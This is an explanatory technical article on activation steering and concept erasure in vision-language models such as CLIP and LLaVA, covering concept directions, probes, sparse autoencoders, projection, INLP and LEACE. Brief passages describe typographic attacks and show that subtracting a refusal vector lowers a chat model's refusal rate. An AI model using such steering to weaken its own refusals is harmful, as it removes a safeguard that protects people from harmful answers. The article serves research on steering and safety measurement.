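# Activation steering for suppressing unwanted concepts in vision-language models

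## What is activation steering, and where can it act in a vision-language model?

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input, while leaving its trained weights unchanged. Someone who has found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as a written word, blond hair or a weapon, can weaken, strengthen or remove that pattern before the network finishes its computation. Researchers developed the technique on language models. Applying it to vision-language models, which process images and text together, is more complicated because an image passes through several distinct parts of the model before the model answers, and an edit made in one part may never affect another.

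Some vision-language models are contrastive, meaning they score how well an image matches a caption. Others are generative and write text about an image. Generative models often contain the image encoder of a contrastive model, so we start with CLIP, a contrastive model.

### One image through CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a single vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, pulling together the vectors of each true pair and pushing apart those of the more than one billion wrong pairings in the batch. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when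 they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP's strongest image encoder, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It divides the image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch consists of 588 raw numbers (196 pixels in three colours). The encoder multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector of 1,024 numbers, then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The results are the patch tokens. The encoder also places a class token in front of them, which starts from the same learned values for every image and ends up as a summary of the whole image.

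All 577 tokens then pass through 24 layers. A layer first applies attention, which moves information between tokens. It does so through 16 attention heads working in parallel, each of which computes, for every token, its own weighted mix of what the tokens hold. A small network (an MLP) then transforms each token separately. If z stands for the token vectors entering a layer, the layer computes

z′ = z + Attention(norm(z))

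z_next = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

where "norm" rescales the vectors. Both steps add their result to what was already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the activation that a steering method edits is most often one token's vector in that sum at one layer. An edit at layer 12 therefore stays in the sum for all later layers to use, unless one of them happens to write something that cancels it.

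After the last layer, CLIP's image encoder uses only the class token, which it rescales and multiplies by one more matrix to produce the image's final embedding. To classify the image, a user writes a caption for each candidate class ("A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat."), runs the captions through the text encoder, and picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday object categories, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an older image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

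### From the image encoder to a written answer

A generative model replaces the caption comparison with a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA from CLIP's image encoder, an open language model named Vicuna, and a connector between them. The connector was a single matrix W:

H = W · Z

Z holds the encoder's patch vectors, and each vector in H has the same length as Vicuna's word vectors. Vicuna processes the vectors in H and the words of the user's question as one sequence, then generates its answer one token at a time. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 instruction-response examples. They never changed the encoder's weights. LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses the 336-pixel encoder from the dog example and a two-layer network as its connector,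 according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024).

Newer models also have an encoder, connector and language model, but they differ in details that matter for steering. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) studied five of them, all under four billion parameters. Only InternVL3.5 had a class token, and it discards that token before the connector. CLIP classifies an image using only the class token's final vector, so an edit to that vector can change CLIP's classification without affecting a generative model that has the same encoder. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, separate connectors carry features from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of the encoder into the language model, so a concept removed only at layer 24 can still reach the language model from the other three layers.

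### Concepts as directions

An activation of 1,024 numbers is a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. Steering relies on the hypothesis that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, represented by vectors called concept directions. Moving the activation along a concept direction should make the network process the input as if it contained more of the concept, and moving it the opposite way should have the reverse effect. Researchers estimate these vectors in several ways, for instance by subtracting the average activation on images without the concept from the average on images with it.

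The hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. Theodoridis and colleagues used a driving simulator to render traffic scenes that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained linear classifiers on the activations at every layer. The classifiers detected the presence of a pedestrian or a traffic barrel with near-perfect accuracy from the middle-to-late layers of the image encoder onwards. They found no explicit direction in the averaged patch vectors for which way a pedestrian was facing, though in some cases, mostly at short range, they could recover this by treating the left and right halves of the image separately. Accuracy also fell with distance, even for presence. Steering by removing a single direction can therefore do little to suppress a concept that has no direction of its own.

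By 2016, image-generation researchers could similarly add a smile to a generated face by shifting its internal vector. For language models, the main starting point is *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023). They ran two prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model processed an unrelated prompt. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues derived directions for honesty, harmlessness and other concepts from sets of contrasting inputs in *Representation Engineering*, and described both addition and projection as ways to use them. In December 2023, Panickssery,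 Gabrieli and colleagues published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (usually cited under the name Rimsky). They averaged the difference over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce the noise from any single pair, and steered Llama 2 Chat on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy.

Prompting changes the text a model receives and fine-tuning changes its weights, whereas steering changes its internal activations and so requires access to them. Steering also takes less compute than fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. For most behaviours, the vector also shifted the model more than a system prompt alone did.

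### Where an edit can go

Steering can act earliest inside the image encoder. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) intervened in the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many learned directions with few active at once, and turned down the directions that matched an unwanted concept. The middle layers worked best. Attention in the remaining layers can spread an edit made there to both the class token and the patch tokens. In principle, the edit also reaches any generative model that uses the encoder, but whether it helps there needs to be tested.

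One can instead edit the final embedding after the encoder has produced it. Joseph and colleagues cite an earlier defence of this kind, in which Materzyńska and colleagues applied a learned transformation to CLIP's output. This is the simplest option because there is only one vector per image to edit and no need to modify the encoder's internals. It is also the most limited, because LLaVA and similar models use the patch vectors rather than the final embedding.

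In a generative model, a third option is to edit the image tokens as they leave the connector and enter the language model. This leaves the user's words unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the edited image tokens. But one image has many tokens (576 in LLaVA-1.5), and a concept may be encoded in a few of them or in nearly all.

The last place steering can act is in the layers of the language model itself, where image and text mix. *SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small trained module, 0.14% of the size of the model it steers. The module takes a description of the desired behaviour and one of its opposite, and computes a separate adjustment for each token, whereas most other methods apply one fixed vector throughout. The choice of which tokens to edit matters a good deal at this stage. Theodoridis and colleagues cite a finding by Kaduri and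 colleagues that the last token of the sequence, from which the model produces the next word, attends mainly to text tokens. Information about the image seems to pass into the text tokens first, so an edit to the image tokens in a late layer may come too late to affect the output.

### What people want to suppress

Written words are the best-known unwanted concept. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to an image so that the model reports that word instead of the object. Joseph and colleagues show an example in which writing "tiger" across an ordinary ImageNet photograph misleads CLIP's zero-shot classification towards "tiger". The attack works because CLIP learned to read as a by-product of training on captioned images.

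A model can misclassify images when it uses personal attributes or backgrounds as shortcuts. Joseph and colleagues suppressed the concept of blond hair to improve CLIP's gender classification on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In Waterbirds, a test set of birds in front of land or water, the background is the shortcut, so a model may misclassify a land bird photographed over a lake.

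One might also want to suppress a named object, so that a model describes a street scene without mentioning the traffic barrel in it. Because the barrel is really there, success makes the description less complete, or makes the answer false if the user asks about the barrel directly. This result is hard to compare on one scale with suppressing the written word "tiger" in an image of a dog, which makes CLIP's answer more accurate.

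The last kind is harmful content. For example, a user might send a photograph of a front-door lock and ask for the quickest way to break in. The unwanted content is usually the model's answer, and the picture may be harmless by itself.

### Removing a concept and adding a behaviour

That difference carries over to the method. To remove a concept is to edit the representation so that the concept no longer makes a difference, for instance by projection, which deletes the part of an activation that lies along the concept's direction. Work on harmful content often does something else: it adds a behaviour, usually refusal. The standard formula, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives it, is

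v′ = v + αr

where v is the activation, r is the vector for the behaviour and α is the steering strength, which here scales an addition. Panickssery and colleagues made their refusal vector from multiple-choice questions, taking the activation at the answer letter that refuses minus the activation at the letter that complies, and averaging. In Llama 2 13B Chat the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering. It rose to 0.86 with α at 1 and fell to 0.56 with α at −1.

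This procedure does not remove the model's representation of the harmful subject. A vision-language model that refuses to discuss the lock may still represent it as clearly as before, and probably must in order to refuse the burglar but help a locksmith's customer. A drop in harmful answers is therefore poor evidence that steering has removed a harmful concept. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that addition also fails to account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so α does not fully determine how the steered model behaves.

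Removing a concept can mean suppressing it or, more strongly, erasing it. Suppression reduces the concept's effect on the model's output, so that the model again identifies the dog with "tiger" written on it as a dog. Erasure means that a stated class of classifier, such as linear classifiers, can no longer read the concept from the activations. The class has to be stated because, as Theodoridis and colleagues note, a concept can persist in a non-linear form that a linear classifier cannot detect. They also found that a linear classifier could read the right answer from the activations when the model answered wrongly. Suppression therefore does not imply erasure, since information can remain in a model without affecting its output.

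Any of these edits may worsen the model's performance on ordinary inputs. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on these inputs with the intervention on, and it is meaningful only when compared with the same model's accuracy without the intervention. If an edit lowered CLIP's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 76.2% to 74.2%, the loss would be two percentage points, however well the edit handled written words.

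For harmful requests, the two other measures are attack success rate and over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, so 30 harmful answers to 200 requests is a rate of 15%. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about which brand of lock the photograph shows. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate needs to be read alongside an over-refusal figure from the same model at the same steering strength.

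## How is the direction of a concept found?

To estimate a concept direction, a researcher runs two sets of inputs through the model, one with the concept and one without it. For written words, these might be photographs with and without a word across them. Each photograph gives one activation at a chosen layer and kind of token, such as the class token at layer 12. The activations form two clouds of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Several methods can derive a single direction from the two clouds, and they can give different directions even when the photographs are the same.

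### Means and linear probes

The simplest way is to subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Computing v needs no training. Subtracting v from the activations of the images with words makes their average equal to that of the images without words. But v does not depend on how activations vary within each set.

A linear probe, meaning a linear classifier of activations, does take account of this. From an activation x it computes a score

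s = w · x + b

and predicts the concept when the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the errors on labelled examples. The weight vector w then serves as the concept direction, because the score rises fastest along it.

A small example shows how far apart v and w can be. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Their average is (2, 1) with the concept and (0, 0) without it. Within each set, both numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so the covariance matrix is

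Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The mean difference is (2, 1). If both clouds are normally distributed with this covariance, the best linear classifier is the linear discriminant, whose weights are

w = Σ⁻¹ · (2, 1) = (4/3) · [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]] · (2, 1) = (2, 0)

This points along (1, 0), about 27 degrees away from the mean difference, and ignores the second number. The second number is higher by 1 on average when the concept is present, but it adds no evidence once the classifier has the first number, because the two rise and fall together within each set. An image whose first number is higher by 2 tends to have a second number that is higher by 0.5 × 2 = 1, whether or not it contains the concept.

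When both sets contain the same number of images, a classifier that uses (1, 0) is right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.8% for one that uses (2, 1). So (1, 0) is better for detecting the concept, while (2, 1) describes how the average activation changes when the concept is present. Subtracting (2, 0) from the average activation with the concept gives (0, 1), which still differs from the average without it. Projecting out (1, 0) also leaves different traces of the concept than projecting out (2, 1).

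Real probes often find a direction between these two. Researchers usually penalise large weights to avoid overfitting, and this pulls w back towards the mean difference. Adding 1 to both variances in Σ, which is one form of such a penalty, turns the direction from (1, 0) to about (1, 0.29). Some constraint like this is hard to avoid, because the covariance matrix of a 1,024-number activation has 524,800 distinct entries, and a few hundred images are too few to estimate them reliably. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had fewer examples than dimensions, so they first compressed the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They kept half as many dimensions as they had examples of the concept, trained the probe on those,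 and mapped its weights back to the full space.

### Paired differences and captions

If the images come in pairs, such as one photograph with and without a word on it, a researcher can subtract within each pair to get a difference d for each. The average of these differences is the mean difference again. The alternative, which Zou and colleagues used, is to apply PCA to them. The first principal component is the leading eigenvector of

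C = (1/n) · (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ)

The first principal component depends heavily on whether the software first subtracts the average difference, as standard PCA does. For example, the differences (2, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 0) from three pairs average to (2, 1). Without the subtraction, the first component is about (1, 0.57), close to the direction of the mean difference. With it, the differences become (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), and the first component is (0, 1), which captures how the pairs vary but not the shift they share.

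PCA does not determine the sign of the direction, since v and −v fit equally well, so someone has to check which one points toward more of the concept. The same property makes PCA useful when a researcher knows that two inputs differ in the concept but not which has more of it. If the labels are reliable, averaging the differences is simpler and less sensitive to a few unusually large ones.

For CLIP, it is possible to do without images, because captions and images share one embedding space:

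v = E_text("a photo of a dog with a word written on it") − E_text("a photo of a dog")

Here E_text is the text encoder. Averaging over many animals, objects and phrasings removes most of what is specific to the dog or the wording. The resulting direction applies only to the final image embedding, since a caption has no counterpart at layer 12 of the image encoder. It also depends on both encoders representing the concept in the same way, which is especially doubtful for written words. A caption that mentions the word "tiger" may get an embedding close to that of a caption about the animal, and the direction would then weaken the representation of real tigers as well.

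### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate directions before anyone has named a concept. It approximates each activation as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·n₁ + f₂(x)·n₂ + …

where each n is a learned direction of length 1, called a feature, and f(x) is how strongly that feature fires on the activation. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the f values, which keeps most of them at zero. A variant called Top-K drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token. Neither needs labels.

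Joseph and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, whose activations have 768 numbers, and gave each one 49,152 features. They trained the general-purpose autoencoders with one pass over ImageNet, and others with two passes over CelebA or Waterbirds to make features relevant to those tests more likely to appear.

Labels come in when someone chooses which features to suppress. Joseph and colleagues split a set of images into D_A, with the unwanted concept, and D_notA, without it. They then selected every feature j for which

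mean of fⱼ over D_A > mean of fⱼ over D_notA + τ

This rule again takes the difference of means, but it uses feature strengths and discards every feature whose difference is at or below the threshold τ. With τ = 1, a feature that averages 1.5 on images with text and 0.2 on images without it passes. A feature that averages 0.9 with text and 0.1 without it fails, although it fires nine times as strongly when text is present. The rule therefore favours features with large values over features that are specific to the concept.

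For hair colour and backgrounds, they tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1 at each layer and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on validation images, both overall and in the worst-performing group. A looser version of this rule let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4% if the worst group gained. The features were therefore selected partly because removing them helps on the task, which doesn't show that they represent the concept.

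For written words, Joseph and colleagues compared photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with the same photographs after adding text. They used the last layer and τ = 1. To catch text features that the threshold had missed, they then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected feature. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total.

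A feature can fire reliably on a concept and still have little influence on the output. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, Joseph and colleagues found 1,322 that clearly changed CLIP's predictions when forced to a high value. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured both properties for all 65,536 features of an autoencoder on layer 22 of CLIP ViT-L/14. They scored how well the images that activate each feature match a named concept. Then they forced the feature on while LLaVA described a blank white image in one word, and compared that word with the concept's name. About 39% of features scored above average on matching a concept and 44% on steering LLaVA's answer, but only 19% did so on both. If the two properties were unrelated, the overlap would be 17%, so in this test, how well a feature matched a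 concept barely predicted whether it could steer the answer. The test switched features on, so it is only indirect evidence about suppressing them.

Some concepts may have no feature. The autoencoder of Kulkarni and colleagues had features for 96% of the concepts in Broden, a set of mostly simple visual concepts, but for only 73% and 55% of those in two larger sets related to ImageNet, even though they had trained it on ImageNet images. To fix this, they deleted the least useful features and trained new ones for concepts that the user names in advance, which gives up part of the advantage of learning without labels.

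Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, show what happens without any selection. They trained a Top-K autoencoder on CLIP's class-token activations and, for each image, amplified every feature that was active. Algebraically, this nearly amounts to

x′ = x + α(x − b)

where b is close to the average activation over the training images and α scales the addition. The formula leaves out an error term that grows when the autoencoder reconstructs the image poorly. In other words, amplifying everything moves an image further from the average image, whatever made it unusual. This raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by at most 4.1 percentage points. When they instead contrasted the features of similar images using those images' true labels, the gain reached 21.4 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the features most useful for reconstructing an activation need not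 be the ones that matter for a task, so good selection is most of the problem.

### What the example images must hold constant

Every one of these estimators picks up whatever differs between the two sets, including things nobody meant to vary. Suppose that a water background adds a vector b to the activation and that a waterbird adds a vector c. If 90% of the waterbird photographs and 10% of the land-bird photographs show water, the mean difference between the two kinds of bird is

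v = c + (0.9 − 0.1)·b = c + 0.8b

The "bird" direction contains most of the background direction. The same problem occurs in reverse when suppressing the background. With equal numbers of each bird, comparing water scenes with land scenes gives b + 0.8c, where b is the background direction and c is the bird direction. Removing b + 0.8c also removes part of the evidence about the bird.

A probe can partly separate a concept from a correlated attribute if the training set contains exceptions, such as waterbirds on land and land birds on water. It will still rely on the correlated attribute when that improves its predictions, and if there are no exceptions, no estimator can separate bird from background. Joseph and colleagues' selection rule has the same weakness. They split the Waterbirds training images by background, so features for the birds themselves can pass the threshold unless both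 groups contain the same mix of birds.

The best remedy is to make the two sets differ only in the concept. Giving both sets the same proportion of water scenes removes the 0.8b term, and using each photograph twice, with and without the concept, also holds constant attributes that nobody listed. The typographic set of Joseph and colleagues holds the object, background and lighting constant in this way. But adding "tiger" to a photograph also adds hard edges and covers part of the picture, so comparing it with the bare photograph gives a direction for overlaid text in general. To isolate the word "tiger", the other set would need different words in the same font, size and position.

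Theodoridis and colleagues came close to this ideal with their rendered traffic scenes. For most concepts, they trained each probe on eight simulated towns and tested it on a town not used in its training, so it could not succeed by recognising particular streets. Real photographs rarely allow such exact pairs.

### Choosing the layer and the token

A direction is specific to the layer and the kind of token it was extracted from. Later layers may represent the same concept along a different direction or at a different scale, so a vector from layer 5 may do nothing useful at layer 20.

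The class token gives one vector per image. For patch tokens, researchers often average over all patches, which dilutes small objects. If a barrel changes 4 of 576 patch vectors, the average changes by only 0.7% as much as each of those vectors. In the simulated scenes, the box around a pedestrian 30 metres away covered about 0.2% of the image, and the box around a traffic barrel about 0.07%. Averaging also discards position, so Theodoridis and colleagues needed separate left and right halves for some concepts.

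Researchers usually choose the layer by trying many. In CLIP, Joseph and colleagues got their best result for blond hair at layers 7 and 8 and for Waterbirds backgrounds at layer 2 (numbered from 0 to 11). They suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate early, before later layers mix them with other things. The evidence for this is thin. For hair, accuracy in the worst group was 81.1% at layers 7 and 8 and 80.6% at layer 11, and under their looser selection rule the best layers became 9 and 5.

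Gan and colleagues, who steered inside the language model, first narrowed the range of layers to search. They blocked attention to the image tokens after a given layer and measured how much accuracy fell, which showed where the model was still taking information from the image. For a three-billion-parameter model, this pointed to layers 5 to 20 out of 26. They then tried each of these layers at six steering strengths (multipliers on the added vector). For spatial questions, the best setting was layer 5, the earliest they tried. A search like this has to use different images from the final test, or it will overstate the gain.

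### Do directions learned from text work on images?

Most generative models contain a language model first trained on text alone, so a direction from that text-only model might still work once the model also handles images. Gan and colleagues tested this on PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B, using directions from the text-only models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A blog version of *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes using 20 example sentences per concept, each with one marked word. For spatial relations the marked word might be "on" in "The cat is on the table", and for counting "three" in "There are three apples". The mean-difference direction was the average activation at the marked words minus the average at the other words in the same sentences. Comparing words within the same sentences keeps the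 topic constant but not the type of word, so the spatial direction may partly separate prepositions from nouns. Gan and colleagues also trained probes on these examples. In addition, they took the sparse autoencoder features that fired on the marked words, used a language model to filter out the irrelevant ones, and averaged the rest.

They added each direction to the image tokens, the text tokens or both, and chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning. The table gives accuracy on 150 other questions per task for directions computed with the mean difference and added to whichever set of tokens worked best.

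| Model | Spatial relations, unsteered | Spatial relations, steered | Counting, unsteered | Counting, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 64.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.7% | 59.3% | 60.7% |

The largest spatial gains are 11 more correct answers out of 150. The counting gains are two to four answers, which could easily be chance.

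Results on five other datasets are stronger evidence, because Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength from CV-Bench and used only 25 or 50 new examples to choose the tokens. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 percentage points with the mean difference, 6.0 with autoencoder features and 3.9 with probes. Adding the best of 30 written instructions to the prompt raised accuracy by 1.0 point. Much of the average gain comes from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple shapes, where Idefics3's accuracy on counting questions rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain for the mean difference is about 4.5 points.

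So directions from text can affect how a model answers questions about images. It is less clear how specific these directions are, because on PaliGemma2-3B the direction for attributes such as colour also improved answers about spatial relations. All these experiments added a direction to improve an answer, and none tested whether a text-derived direction can suppress a visual concept. The closest is a demonstration in which Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange square and added a "red" feature from Gemma-2-9B to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer moved from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

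### Testing probe directions in driving models

A probe can find a direction that predicts a concept but that the model never uses. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore checked their probe directions in several ways, on all five of their models and on a second training variant of one of them.

They first compared directions across objects. If a probe had found the concept "something is present", its direction for pedestrians should resemble its direction for traffic barrels. Directions for matching concepts were more alike than those for different concepts, though the match was much weaker in InternVL3.5. For the concept of which way a pedestrian or bicycle was moving, the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.20. They also applied the probes to real street photographs with pedestrians about five metres away. The probes correctly identified a pedestrian's presence in 82% to 98% of 168 images,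 depending on the model, and the number of pedestrians in 62% to 90% of 52 images.

They had trained the probes on standardised activations, so to get steering directions for the raw activations, they divided each weight by the standard deviation of its dimension and scaled the result to length 1. The counting probe had a separate weight vector for each number from zero to four, so they used the vector for "two" minus the vector for "one". They then added or subtracted these directions in the language model while it described a scene. For presence and counting, they edited only the image tokens at an early layer. For left and right, they edited a late layer and included the last token, because by that layer it already holds a summary of the scene.

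In one example, steering removed a person crossing a rural road from Ovis2.5's description but kept the road and barn. In a less clean edit, it removed a traffic barrel from InternVL3.5's description, but the new description mentioned a barrier and a fence.

The study's appendix reports success rates on 50 scenes per model and concept. Removing a pedestrian or barrel worked in 94% to 100% of cases, changing which side of the road a pedestrian was on in 88% to 100%, and switching a truck's blinker to the other side in 77% to 100%. Turning one pedestrian into two worked in 74% to 98% of cases and turning one barrel into two in 43% to 71%, excluding DriveFusionQA, a model that its developers had fine-tuned for driving. Steering did not change the direction of movement, which is consistent with the probes finding no clear activation direction for that concept.

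These rates are close to a best case. Theodoridis and colleagues tried five steering strengths per scene and counted the scene as a success if at least one strength changed the description as intended and left the rest accurate. They excluded scenes where the unsteered description never mentioned the concept, so the 100% rate for removing barrels in DriveFusionQA is based on five scenes. They also report no comparison with random directions of the same length, which could show how often any disturbance of that size makes a description lose an object.

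An accurate probe does not guarantee that steering will work. Probes predicted the number of pedestrians well from DriveFusionQA's activations, yet steering changed the description from one pedestrian to two in only 3 of 38 scenes. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened the link between this information and the model's answers, but they did not search for the best layer or tokens to steer, so a poor choice of either could also explain the failure.

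## What does removing a direction do, and what does it leave behind?

Once a researcher has a direction for a concept, the simplest edit is to subtract a multiple of it from every activation:

x′ = x − αv

Here x is the activation, v is the direction and α is the steering strength, which scales the subtraction. Projection instead measures how far each activation extends along the direction and removes exactly that much:

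x′ = x − (u · x)u

where u is v rescaled to length 1.

Subtracting a fixed vector and projecting out the direction differ most on images that lack the concept. In a two-dimensional example, an image with the concept has activation (4, 3), an image without it has activation (0, 3), and the concept direction is u = (1, 0). Subtracting 4u moves the first activation to (0, 3) but also moves the second to (−4, 3). Later layers may respond to this as if it were the concept's opposite, or in some other unintended way. Projecting out u also moves the first activation to (0, 3) but leaves the second unchanged.

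Ordinary projection sets every activation's component along u to zero, which assumes that zero means "concept absent". If images without the concept average 1 along u, projection pushes them below their normal value. Subtracting (u · x − 1)u is then better, because it sets every activation's component along u to 1.

A strength can scale projection too:

x′ = x − α(u · x)u

Setting α = 1 removes the component along u, α = 0.9 leaves a tenth of it, and α = 2 flips its sign, so that (4, 3) becomes (−4, 3). *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a partial projection of this kind to the image tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, with a strength learned in training. It targets the directions along which the current image's tokens vary most, not a labelled concept.

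Only a full projection (α = 1) destroys information. After a projection at α = 0.9, multiplying the remaining component along u by 10 restores the original activation. Subtracting 4u can likewise be undone by adding 4u back. A classifier trained on the edited activations can therefore do as well as one trained on the originals. These reversible edits can still suppress a concept, because the model's later layers are not retrained to compensate.

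### Removing several directions

If a concept varies along several directions, one can make them the columns of a matrix A and multiply each activation by

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions. For example, take the activation (2, 1, 5) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The formula gives (0, 0, 5). Computing the two components separately and subtracting both would give (−1.5, −0.5, 5), because the directions overlap and the calculation counts part of the activation twice.

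Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, used this formula on CLIP. The columns of A were embeddings of captions that describe an unwanted attribute, such as a photo of a man or of a woman. They applied P to the caption embeddings of the classes and left the images alone. Since P is symmetric,

(Pz) · x = z · (Px)

for any caption z and image x, so the dot product is the same as if they had projected the image. The image embedding itself still contains the attribute, however, and another classifier could use it.

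A few captions may describe an attribute poorly. Chuang and colleagues therefore added pairs of captions that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If d is the difference between the two embeddings of a pair, the calibrated matrix is

P* = P(I + λ · (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + …))⁻¹

With a single pair, the inverse divides the component along d by 1 + λ‖d‖², so a larger λ or a larger difference shrinks it more. In hair-colour classification on CelebA, with gender as the unwanted attribute, plain projection lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy in the worst-performing group from 72.8% to 71.1%. The calibrated version raised it to 76.1%.

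Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds the directions to remove by training a series of linear classifiers. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict a concept, projected out its weight vector, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension. They tested INLP on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, and tried to remove the distinction between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "she" minus "he", left it at 80.7%.

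In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied INLP to CLIP and similar models so that a search for "Indian person" would favour some Indian states less. They interpolated between the original and projected embeddings to limit the damage, and CLIP ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 63.1%. Interpolating also keeps some of the information that INLP would have removed.

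### Which direction has to go

The number of rounds INLP needs depends on which direction it removes first. In the earlier example, the average activations are (2, 1) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, and the best linear classifier uses the direction (1, 0). Projecting out (1, 0) changes the averages to (0, 1) and (0, 0). They still differ in the second number, so a new classifier that uses it is right 69.1% of the time, down from 84.1%. A second round would remove (0, 1) as well, and every activation would become (0, 0).

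Projecting out the mean difference (2, 1) moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step and leaves the component along the perpendicular direction (1, −2) unchanged. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested this on word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* and found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed the nearest neighbours of unrelated words less, but INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations.

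Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a concept is linearly erased exactly when its classes have the same mean activation. "Linearly erased" means that no linear predictor, even one trained after the edit, has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the log loss commonly used to train probes.

If both classes have mean μ, a linear predictor's score w · x + b averages w · μ + b in each class. With a convex loss, the average loss in each class is at least the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality), so a constant score of w · μ + b does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ by δ and the classes are equally common, a predictor that always outputs 50% can be improved by adding a small weight vector εδ, with ε > 0. To first order, this changes the log loss by −ε‖δ‖²/4, which is negative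 whenever δ is not zero.

The theorem is about loss, so a linear score can still be informative by other measures. Suppose 90% of images with the concept score −1 and the rest score 9, while images without it score 1 and −9 in the same proportions. Both means are zero, but a cut-off at zero classifies 90% of the images correctly.

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that consist of multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant. It first rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction. It then projects out the mean difference and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values this comes to

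x′ = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] · δ

where μ is the mean over all images, δ is the mean difference and w is the best linear classifier's direction. LEACE thus uses w to measure how much of the concept is present and removes that amount along δ. In the example, with equally many images in each class, μ is (1, 0.5), and the formula becomes

x′ = x − [(x₁ − 1)/2] · (2, 1)

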